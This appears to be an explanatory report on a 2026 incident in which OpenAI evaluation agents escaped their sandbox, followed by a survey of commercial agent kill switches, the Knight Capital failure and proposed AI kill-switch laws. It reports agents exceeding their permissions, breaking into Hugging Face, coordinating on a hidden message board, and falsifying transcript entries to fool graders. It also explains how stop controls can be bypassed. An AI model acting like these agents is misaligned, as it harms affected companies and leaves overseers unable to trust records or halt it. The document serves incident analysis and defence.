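The alert on 19 July was about unusual requests involving identities and permissions on the software server, and nothing in it suggested a link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems, and that its investigation had also identified the same outside account and OpenAI's server.

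### What each team knew

At least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board before the company opened the incident on 5 July. The internal team had noticed it in late May, and the responders to the June alert had linked it to ExploitGym. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how significant the communication was.

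OpenAI therefore responded as it would to a compromised server. It took the server offline, revoked credentials, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported the main one to the server's developer. These repairs were reasonable for a break-in by one intruder, but they didn't address why so many agents were trying to get out or what the agents had been telling one another. The evaluations restarted within two days of the incident being opened.

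OpenAI doesn't explain why the earlier findings failed to reach these leaders, but it says that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams. Plausibly, researchers saw the notes as an oddity of training while security staff saw the misuse of a server, and neither recognised that a group was forming. The person who runs a single agent is likely to notice both its odd behaviour and the consequences, but in a large fleet, one team may own the agents, another the server they share and a third the network.

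Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The criticism matters most for 27 June, when staff were looking at the right alert, evaluation and server. Outsiders don't know what staff thought the risk was or whether they had the authority to stop the run, so they can't tell whether the fault lay in their judgement, their instructions or the pressure to finish the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

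A shared incident record for the software server might have connected these observations. The team that noticed the board in May would have added an entry, and whoever opened the July incident would have found it. An agent registry alone wouldn't have been enough, because the problem was how the agents used something they shared.

### What ended the activity at each stage

Clearing the board had little lasting effect. Mynavi News reports that the messages disappeared only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day, agents had a new way to communicate through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks the first board existed, so deleting the messages didn't remove what the model had learned in training.

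The next interruption came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they doubt that so many budgets ran out together and think some outside process probably ended the runs. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this wasn't a response to it.

Losing the coordinators slowed the agents but didn't stop them. Almost a day later, the remaining agents downloaded source code from Hugging Face. They could keep going because they still had working credentials and could still read what the others had posted.

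Hugging Face ended most of the remaining activity on 13 July by locking the agents out of its systems. It also had them removed from an outside computer they were using as a base. Some agents' credentials stopped working, and at least one agent interpreted the errors as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Revoking access stopped the agents from doing more damage at Hugging Face, but they were still running at OpenAI.

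OpenAI left its evaluations running for another six days. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require the earlier agents to still be running.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. Responders also had to clean up what the agents had built, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 storage areas that agents used for messages.

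OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models. On 29 July it found another version still in use and shut that down too. The first shutdown had missed it, just as a company can miss an agent that isn't in its registry.

### How the investigators read the traces

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files in it, and estimated that several thousand more remained unidentified.

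OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board. The investigators could check whether any were missing because the board's messages were recorded separately. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

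No one could have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, summarise what they found and pick out passages for people to inspect. The investigators also sorted messages by type and purpose. Simple text patterns assigned about 93% of the board's entries to a type, such as a question, a result or part of a file. Sorting by purpose was harder, and the classifier often confused attempts to trick the grader with attempts to alter records, so the investigators combined the two categories.

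The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events by estimating when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate times for each run as a whole. They warn that these estimates may be slightly wrong.

The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing Anthropic's 30,000 agents once would cost $9 million. Most runs are much shorter than these, but a company should still expect to investigate only a small part of a large fleet in this depth.

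### False entries in the traces

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that didn't match what the agent had done or the results it had received. Agents had found a way to falsify part of the record and shared the method on the board. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They searched for subtler falsifications and found none, but they can't rule them out because well-made ones would be hard to detect.

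The 7% includes transcripts with only one false entry among thousands, so the share of false entries was far smaller. It is also a poor estimate for the whole fleet, because the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. However, at least 20% of these agents expressed a clear interest in altering their records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not people.

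OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This appears to conflict with the investigators' finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Anyone auditing a fleet needs to establish in advance which records an agent can reach.

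An agent usually couldn't hide everything, because falsifying the transcript took some preparation that remained visible in it. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents didn't manage to remove earlier entries. A gateway that keeps its own record of each request would offer better protection, because investigators could use that record to detect a false transcript. This works only if the gateway itself is secure, and in this case the agents gained administrator access to the server that passed their requests on.

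### What the investigation could not settle

The most awkward limitation of the investigation was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They found ordinary mistakes and poor judgement, and saw that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which could make the agents seem better intentioned or more capable than they were.

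People misread the material too. A word recurring in the messages was an agent's name, usually that of the successor that coordinated much of the work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it named a phase of one of the group's projects.

They also couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't test their explanations of its behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier activity in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and when therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

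METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. In a footnote to the PDF edition, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this makes the report more credible, but it doesn't make up for the lack of an outside review of how OpenAI responded.

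### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI removed the software server from its research sandboxes and is restricting their internet access. High-risk work must now run in more strongly isolated environments, with two independent layers of network control. These measures leave agents fewer services through which to reach one another or the outside world. On 18 August, the company said it was also slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

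OpenAI has expanded its use of software that checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

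An earlier alert wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, so the new response rule is the more important change. In the most serious cases, the monitoring system now pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June responders would have needed proof that the run was safe in order to let it continue. OpenAI is also defining which teams must take part in such a response and who may order a stop.

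Two further remedies were still in development in late August. One is a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test. The other is a circuit breaker that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. Together they could remove much of the delay of 19 July, but the circuit breaker would also interrupt healthy runs whenever a false alarm went unanswered.

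Finally, OpenAI tested what its commercial safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and the software around it reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI can't use all these safeguards in every evaluation, because some tests measure what a model can do without them.

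If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would still have been willing to attack. On 11 July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. Only a test with many communicating agents could show whether 12 willing agents would likewise draw in others that had the full safeguards.

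## How commercial kill switches stop agents

In late August 2026, OpenAI was still building a tool to halt its evaluations across the company. Several software vendors sell, or are about to sell, similar tools as "kill switches". These products act at different points, so an agent stopped at one may continue at another.

### Four products

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, has a kill switch that prevents an agent from getting new credentials. An administrator disables three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server, which issues access tokens (temporary passes to other systems, not the tokens that measure text). According to Okta's support page, suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger the switch automatically, though the company plans to add this. A circuit breaker that trips on measured losses would still need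 a person to disable the agent. If each step takes a minute, stopping 1,000 agents takes 50 hours, unless the administrator can script the steps.

The security company CrowdStrike includes a kill switch in its Falcon Guardian product. DQ Channels, a trade publication, reports that the switch stops an agent's execution at the gateway, blocks it from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cuts its access to the company network. CrowdStrike plans to add a way to end the agent's process on the computer itself. Until then, an agent stopped at the gateway may still be able to change files on that computer.

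MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, has announced a kill switch for its gateway but has not yet released it to all customers. MuleSoft says the switch will block traffic to an agent and revoke its access tokens at the same time. Staff can trigger the switch from a chat program such as Slack, and other software can trigger it directly.

JetStream Security's kill switch stops one agent by revoking its access permissions and leaves the others running, and staff can reverse the stop later, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*.

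All four accounts come from the vendors or repeat their claims, so they are evidence of what the products are meant to do but not of how well they do it.

### A credential valid for an hour

After an administrator disables Okta's three components, the agent can't get new access tokens. Tokens it already has remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

Suppose 1,000 agents take two actions a minute, and each has just received a token valid for an hour. If the company only refuses to issue new tokens, the agents can take 1,000 × 2 × 60 = 120,000 more actions before their current ones expire. If the agents renewed their tokens at different times, the average token has half an hour left, and the total is about 60,000. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, 120,000 actions would include 960 irreversible ones.

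| Token lifetime | Most actions after the stop | Average with staggered renewals | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 hour | 120,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 hours | 960,000 | 480,000 | 125 |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, recommends the shortest practical lifetime, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC published this advice on 20 August 2026 and will later replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

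Short-lived tokens make the fleet more dependent on the server that issues them. If agents renew only when a token expires, a five-minute outage stops every agent with five-minute tokens, but only about one in twelve with one-hour tokens.

Revoking existing tokens is faster than waiting for them to expire, but it works only if the system that receives a token can detect the revocation. Some systems check every token with the issuer. Others save time by checking only the token's signature and expiry time, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires.

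Agents may also hold API keys, server login keys, or logged-in sessions. Many keys have no expiry date, so an agent with one can keep working indefinitely if the company only stops issuing new credentials. OpenAI advises companies that suspend an agent to stop issuing it credentials, end its tasks and sessions, and notify the other systems that accept its credentials.

### The layers a stop has to reach

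The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than ending the agent's process. The organisation may also have to restrict network access quickly and break the connection between the agents and the servers that run their model. Other layers matter too:

| Layer | What continues if the stop misses it | Products with a described control |
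|---|---|---|
| Running process | Commands and file changes on the agent's computer | CrowdStrike (planned) |
| Scheduler | New copies replace the stopped ones | CrowdStrike, on chosen computers |
| Credentials | Access to every system that still accepts them | Okta, MuleSoft, JetStream |
| Gateway | Calls to tools and models by the usual route | CrowdStrike, MuleSoft |
| Network | Direct connections that bypass the gateway | CrowdStrike |
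| Model access | The agent's choice of new actions | MuleSoft, through credentials |
| Subagents | Work the agent has delegated | None |
| Queued work | Payments, e-mails and jobs already handed over | None |
| Shared storage | Other agents' use of saved plans, notes and passwords | None |

The product descriptions are short, so "none" means only that no vendor mentions such a control. A customer should ask about the last three layers before buying.

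Cutting off the model prevents an agent from choosing another action, but it doesn't interrupt one that has already begun. The Anthropic agent that deleted about 200 computing jobs used a single command, which would probably have kept running if someone had cut off the model halfway through.

MuleSoft's design could let a company quickly cut off a whole fleet's access to its model. Agents hold a reference to the model provider's key instead of the key itself, and the gateway picks up any change to the key at the next call. MuleSoft presents this as a way to replace keys, but disabling the key would presumably cut off every agent that uses it almost as quickly. A warehouse agent whose model is billed to the team's own account would be unaffected.

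When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company has no provider account to suspend. It has to block the agents' access to the model or shut the model down, and a shutdown would also stop any agents using the model that are working properly. This is the case at the NCSC's strictest level of network restriction, where agents have no outside connections and use a local model.

If staff cut an agent's network access before ending its process, the command to end the process may never reach the agent, and the record of its last actions may never reach the central trace. Staff could instead block every connection except those to the trace storage and the stop control. This would be easier if they followed the NCSC's recommendation to deny network access by default and allow only necessary connections.

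### Relaunched agents and orphaned subagents

Companies often run programs under a scheduler that restarts them after a crash. If someone ends an agent's process without changing the scheduler's settings, the scheduler may start a replacement within seconds, which may load the latest checkpoint and continue the same task, possibly with a new budget. Similarly, stopping one session started by an Anthropic deployment doesn't prevent the deployment from starting the next. Staff therefore need to disable the scheduler's instructions before ending the processes.

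CrowdStrike's block on relaunching covers the computers an administrator selects. If the scheduler can also use other computers, it may be able to relaunch the agent there. Blocking the agent's identity at every system the agent uses would be safer, provided the relaunched agent doesn't get a new identity.

An orphaned subagent is one that keeps running after its orchestrator has stopped. In the earlier example of 31 agents working on one task, stopping only the orchestrator would orphan the other 30. At two actions a minute each, they would take 3,600 actions an hour, with no orchestrator to collect their results.

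The gateway can stop all 31 subagents by refusing any request that carries the task's trace identifier. Subagents will keep running if their requests have lost the identifier or bypass the gateway.

Another method is a lease, which is permission to work that expires unless the control plane renews it. With one-minute leases, the 30 subagents could take at most about 60 more actions after the company stopped renewing the leases, even if no stop command reached them. The software around each agent has to enforce the lease, since the model might ignore it. A broken connection to the control plane would also stop healthy agents within a minute.

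Neither method stops an agent that belongs to another company. If a purchasing agent has asked a supplier's agent to prepare an order, stopping the purchasing agent doesn't cancel the request. OpenAI tells responders to verify that delegated work has stopped, so somebody would have to contact the supplier.

### Queued work and shared storage

Stopping an agent doesn't stop work it has already passed to another system. If the invoice agents add payments to a queue that the bank collects at 6 p.m., someone who stops the agents at 5 p.m. also has to freeze the queue before 6 p.m. to stop the payments.

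MuleSoft offers a choice between a soft stop, which lets current work finish, and a hard stop, which ends traffic to the agent immediately. If each of 1,000 agents has three actions in progress, a soft stop lets all 3,000 go through. That is sensible before routine maintenance, but a poor choice if the actions are wrong payments. A hard stop prevents more harm but may leave work half done, for example with only some of a catalogue's prices updated.

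Shared storage can carry a fault from one agent to the next, because an agent may have saved a false price, a stolen password or a malicious instruction that another agent later reads. At OpenAI, agents used material left by earlier ones to regain administrator access. Deleting everything would destroy evidence, so a company should save a protected copy for its investigators and block agents from the original until someone has checked it.

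### How much of the fleet to stop

MuleSoft's switch can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant, which is one organisation's separate part of a shared platform. Its announcement doesn't mention stopping all agents on one prompt version or in one workflow, although other software could trigger the switch for each agent on a list. A fleet needs several of these scopes:

| Scope | Suitable problem | What staff must know |
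|---|---|---|
| One agent | One copy is stuck in a loop | Its identity |
| One version | A faulty prompt has gone out | Which version every agent is running |
| One workflow | Agents are passing on bad data | Which agents and subagents share the task |
| One owner | Someone has stolen a team's account | Which agents belong to the team |
| Everything | Many agents act strangely and nobody knows why | Every agent, or a checkpoint they all have to use |

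Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents are running a faulty prompt version, but the registry lists only 45 of them. If staff stop that version, the five unlisted agents will still take 600 actions over the next hour. Stopping all 1,000 agents for that hour would prevent those actions but also delay 114,000 actions by healthy agents. This is worthwhile only if one faulty action does more than 190 times as much harm as delaying a healthy one. That might be true of payments to the wrong supplier, but probably not of badly worded e-mails.

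Briefly pausing every agent may be a good compromise. If the company pauses all 1,000 agents for ten minutes, it delays 19,000 actions by healthy agents, but it can use that time to check which version each agent is running and then release the healthy ones.

The company can also stop one capability across the whole fleet. OpenAI recommends keeping an emergency way to disable a risky tool or connection, and removing the narrowest capability that will end the danger. If the payment tool is at fault, the company can block it while invoice agents continue to read invoices and prepare drafts. The company doesn't need a list of the faulty agents, provided every payment goes through that tool.

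Agents that share a credential are hard to stop separately. If 50 invoice agents log in with the same key, revoking it stops all of them, and a log of the key's use can't show which one made a payment. The NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent. With Okta, it also matters whether agents share an authorisation server, because disabling it could prevent all of them from getting new tokens.

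### Who can order a stop

A manual switch works only if someone with the authority to use it notices the problem. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He argues that someone must be able to stop it "without a meeting". The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, and allowing night and weekend work once the controls have proved effective.

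Telukunta and colleagues make a related proposal based on the management theorist Stafford Beer's "algedonic channel", which carries severe warnings to the responsible person, bypassing the usual hierarchy. For a fleet, the same alert could go directly to an engineer on duty and to the person with authority to stop everything.

Giving more people access to the switch speeds up the response but increases the risk of mistakes and sabotage. If a Slack message can stop an entire tenant, someone who takes over an engineer's Slack account may be able to stop it too. A company could let any engineer on duty stop a single agent but require a second person to confirm a stop of the whole fleet. The second person must be available at all hours, or the rule will delay the most urgent stops.

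Software could trigger some stops faster than a person could. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to small, clearly defined measures that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. An automatic rule would be suitable for suspending an agent that sends the same request 1,000 times. A rule that could stop 1,000 agents because their spending had doubled would need more care, since the increase might be legitimate.

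The first warning that an agent is misbehaving may come from outside the company, so the NCSC recommends making agents' activity easy for others to identify, for example by using internet addresses that lead back to the company. A supplier flooded with orders could then tell the company to stop its agents. Traceable addresses would have helped less in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents operated from an outside computer.

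### Stopping a payment and undoing it

Stopping the agents prevents further payments but doesn't cancel or recover those already issued. Suppose the fleet has issued 100 wrong payments of $5,000 by the time someone stops it. Twenty are still in the company's own queue, 50 are pending at the bank, and 30 have reached the recipients. The company can delete the first 20, worth $100,000, but it has to ask the bank to cancel the 50 pending payments, worth $250,000, and the recipients to return the other $150,000.

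A commentary in Gulf News uses a similar payment example to argue that an emergency response must check the activity's effects as well as stop it. It warns that a quiet dashboard can make an incident look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The company should check the payment system and the bank, since the agents' own records may show only that they sent an instruction.

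OpenAI's guide divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. In this example, staff would halt the agents, disable the payment tool, try to recover the 100 payments, and then correct the rule or prompt that caused them. Stopping and containing the agents might take minutes, but recovery could take weeks.

MuleSoft says its "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, with no manual data repairs. This is useful after a false alarm, but after a real fault, the restored state may still include the malicious instruction or wrong price that caused the problem, and the agent may resume its plan and make another bad payment. Restoring the agent also doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

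Even if the stop was a false alarm, an agent's earlier state may be out of date when it resumes. An agent that was about to buy filters at $4 each could complete the order an hour later without checking whether the price had changed. It is safest for agents to recheck prices, balances and approvals before any consequential action.

Restarting the whole fleet can also trigger many agents at once. If 1,000 agents have been idle for an hour, they may all find overdue work and send requests at the same moment. The company could restart 50, check the results, and restart the rest in groups. Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who may approve a restart, because engineers and business staff know about different risks. OpenAI advises writing down the conditions for resuming each deployment.

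### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped all activity. The organisation should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, and give them no access to live systems until they pass. Testing an agent alone can't reveal an orphaned subagent or a group that continues after losing its coordinator.

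OpenAI also recommends that companies run drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before they give agents broad autonomy. Telukunta and colleagues take a similar idea from software operations, where engineers deliberately cause faults to test whether safeguards work.

The proposal, OpenAI's guide and the descriptions of the four products give no measured stopping times from such a drill. MuleSoft says that it revokes tokens "instantly", but revoking tokens is only one step in stopping a working fleet. The best-documented time comes from a real emergency, when OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its runs.

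A useful drill would measure the time from the stop order to the last action by any agent, and count the actions in between. The average stopping time can be misleading for a large fleet. If each agent has a 99% chance of stopping within a minute, about ten of 1,000 will still be running when the minute ends.

The company should take these measurements at the systems that receive the agents' requests. A dashboard might show an agent as stopped because the control plane sent the command, but the payment system would show whether requests were still arriving. During a drill on the whole fleet, a request that still arrives may also reveal an agent missing from the registry. A drill in a separate test environment would be less disruptive but couldn't find those agents.

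The drill also has to last long enough to catch delayed activity. An agent may be quiet for ten minutes only because it is waiting for a reply, or a scheduler may start a new batch at midnight. In a fleet with one-hour tokens and a nightly schedule, staff should keep watching until the next morning. They should also test whether the systems reject a token issued just before the stop, because an idle agent may still hold one that works.

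## Legal duties to stop: Knight Capital and the AI Kill Switch Act

Most companies can choose whether to run a stand-down drill, but regulators in the United States and Europe require firms that trade shares by computer to limit what their systems can do and to be able to stop them. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke the American rule on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

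Knight ran copies of one program on eight servers, though the software contained no language model. The failure combined an outdated copy, unread warnings, a harmful rollback and a missing limit on total exposure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

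### The eighth server

Knight's order router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme that was starting on 1 August. From 27 July, technicians installed this code on a few servers at a time. One technician missed the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

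The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which from then on had no way to stop. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

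Releasing the code in stages didn't help, probably because no orders with the flag arrived until the programme began. On 1 August, 212 customer orders went through the defective code and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived.

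Once trading started, Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept sending orders. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those servers began running Power Peg too. A company can make the same mistake by restoring an old prompt after changing its tools.

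### Limits on single orders and the missing total

Knight did have controls on single orders. One kept the price of each customer order within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. A check on order size wouldn't have caught much either, because the average trade was about 100 shares.

Knight also had position limits for some trading groups, but these did not count orders still waiting to trade. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. If the $6.65 billion in positions had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

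Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The router also didn't compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, although another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

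Knight already had technology that automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their losses passed a limit. It also had a warning from a smaller incident in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, it would have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to investigate a serious alert.

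Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The settlement was less than 3% of what the firm lost on the trades.

### Firm-wide limits before each trade

The SEC had adopted the rule, known as Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires two kinds of financial control. A broker must reject single orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It must also reject any order that would exceed a limit set in advance for the customer or for the broker as a whole. This limit resembles Mohammadi's shared budget for purchasing agents, because in both cases the system adds up the total and refuses an order before it goes out.

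The rule also requires the broker that provides market access to keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", even if a customer designed and runs the trading algorithm. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC didn't accept this as certifying that the controls complied.

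*Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists failings that are still common among firms. One is relying on several separate control systems without considering them together, so that nobody notices when one customer sends excessive messages through different connections. Another is raising a limit for the day without making sure that it returns to normal. A company that raises an agent's budget to finish a task could easily forget to lower it again.

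### One decision to cancel every order

The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, have applied since January 2018. Article 12, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Stopping an algorithm therefore depends on knowing which orders came from it, much as stopping one prompt version depends on knowing which agents run it.

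In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said a firm can combine several switches with written procedures instead of connecting a single button to all its systems. One decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them. This seems a sensible standard for agent fleets too, since a company may have agents from several vendors and no software that controls them all.

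Other articles cover stages before and after the stop. British law retains them in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*:

| Duty under RTS 6 | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named employee restarts it | 212 orders produced about 19,000 trades each |
| Send real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | 97 e-mails went unheeded for up to 89 minutes |
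| Be able to calculate the firm's outstanding exposure in real time | The monitoring tool fell behind |
| Test the arrangements for shutdown and recovery every year | Staff had no procedure for a serious incident |

The first duty would probably have made the biggest difference. If Knight had capped each customer order at 1,000 trades, the 212 orders could have produced no more than 212,000 trades instead of 4 million. The power to cancel would have helped less, because it covers only orders that haven't yet traded.

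Another EU regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, covers the prevention of disorderly trading in Article 18. Under the text published by Better Regulation, a trading venue must be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at a regulator's request, and to cancel the member's unexecuted orders if the member asks. The venue can therefore still block a firm's orders if the firm's own stop control fails.

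### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The draft applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers any company that runs such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

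Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines this as an incident outside structured testing in which the system interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

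After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident has occurred and order the company to take any of the four actions. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

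The clause on unintended goals sets no minimum level of damage. Read literally, it might cover the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription without being asked. Large fleets produce small deviations like this every day, so a literal reading could overwhelm the department with reports about minor faults. The bill lets the department revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not the definition of an incident.

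The bill might also not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could therefore argue that the incident falls under the exception for structured testing. The department could reply that the bill describes red-teaming, the main kind of testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not one. Congress could settle the question by adding that the exception ends when a system gets out of the test environment.

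### A switch for a model and a switch for a fleet

The bill regulates companies that supply an expensive model to others. It places no duty on a bank or manufacturer that runs 1,000 agents on that model only for its own use. The bank would comply with the bill even if it had no registry, no shared budget and no way to stop its agents.

The supplier's switches would still affect the bank's fleet. If 50 of the bank's 1,000 agents were running a faulty prompt, the supplier could suspend the bank's account, but that would stop all 1,000 if they share it. To stop only the 50, the supplier would have to recognise their pattern of use, which the bank is much better placed to do. If the bank's agents used models from three suppliers, all three would have to act. And if the department ordered a complete shutdown of the model, every other customer's agents that use it would stop too, faulty or not.

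John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler bill in the Senate, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the model's developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a step that requires every senator's consent, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

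The proposal closest to fleet control is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Most of these are tasks for a registry. The Frontier Act, also described by WLRN, applies at an earlier stage and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

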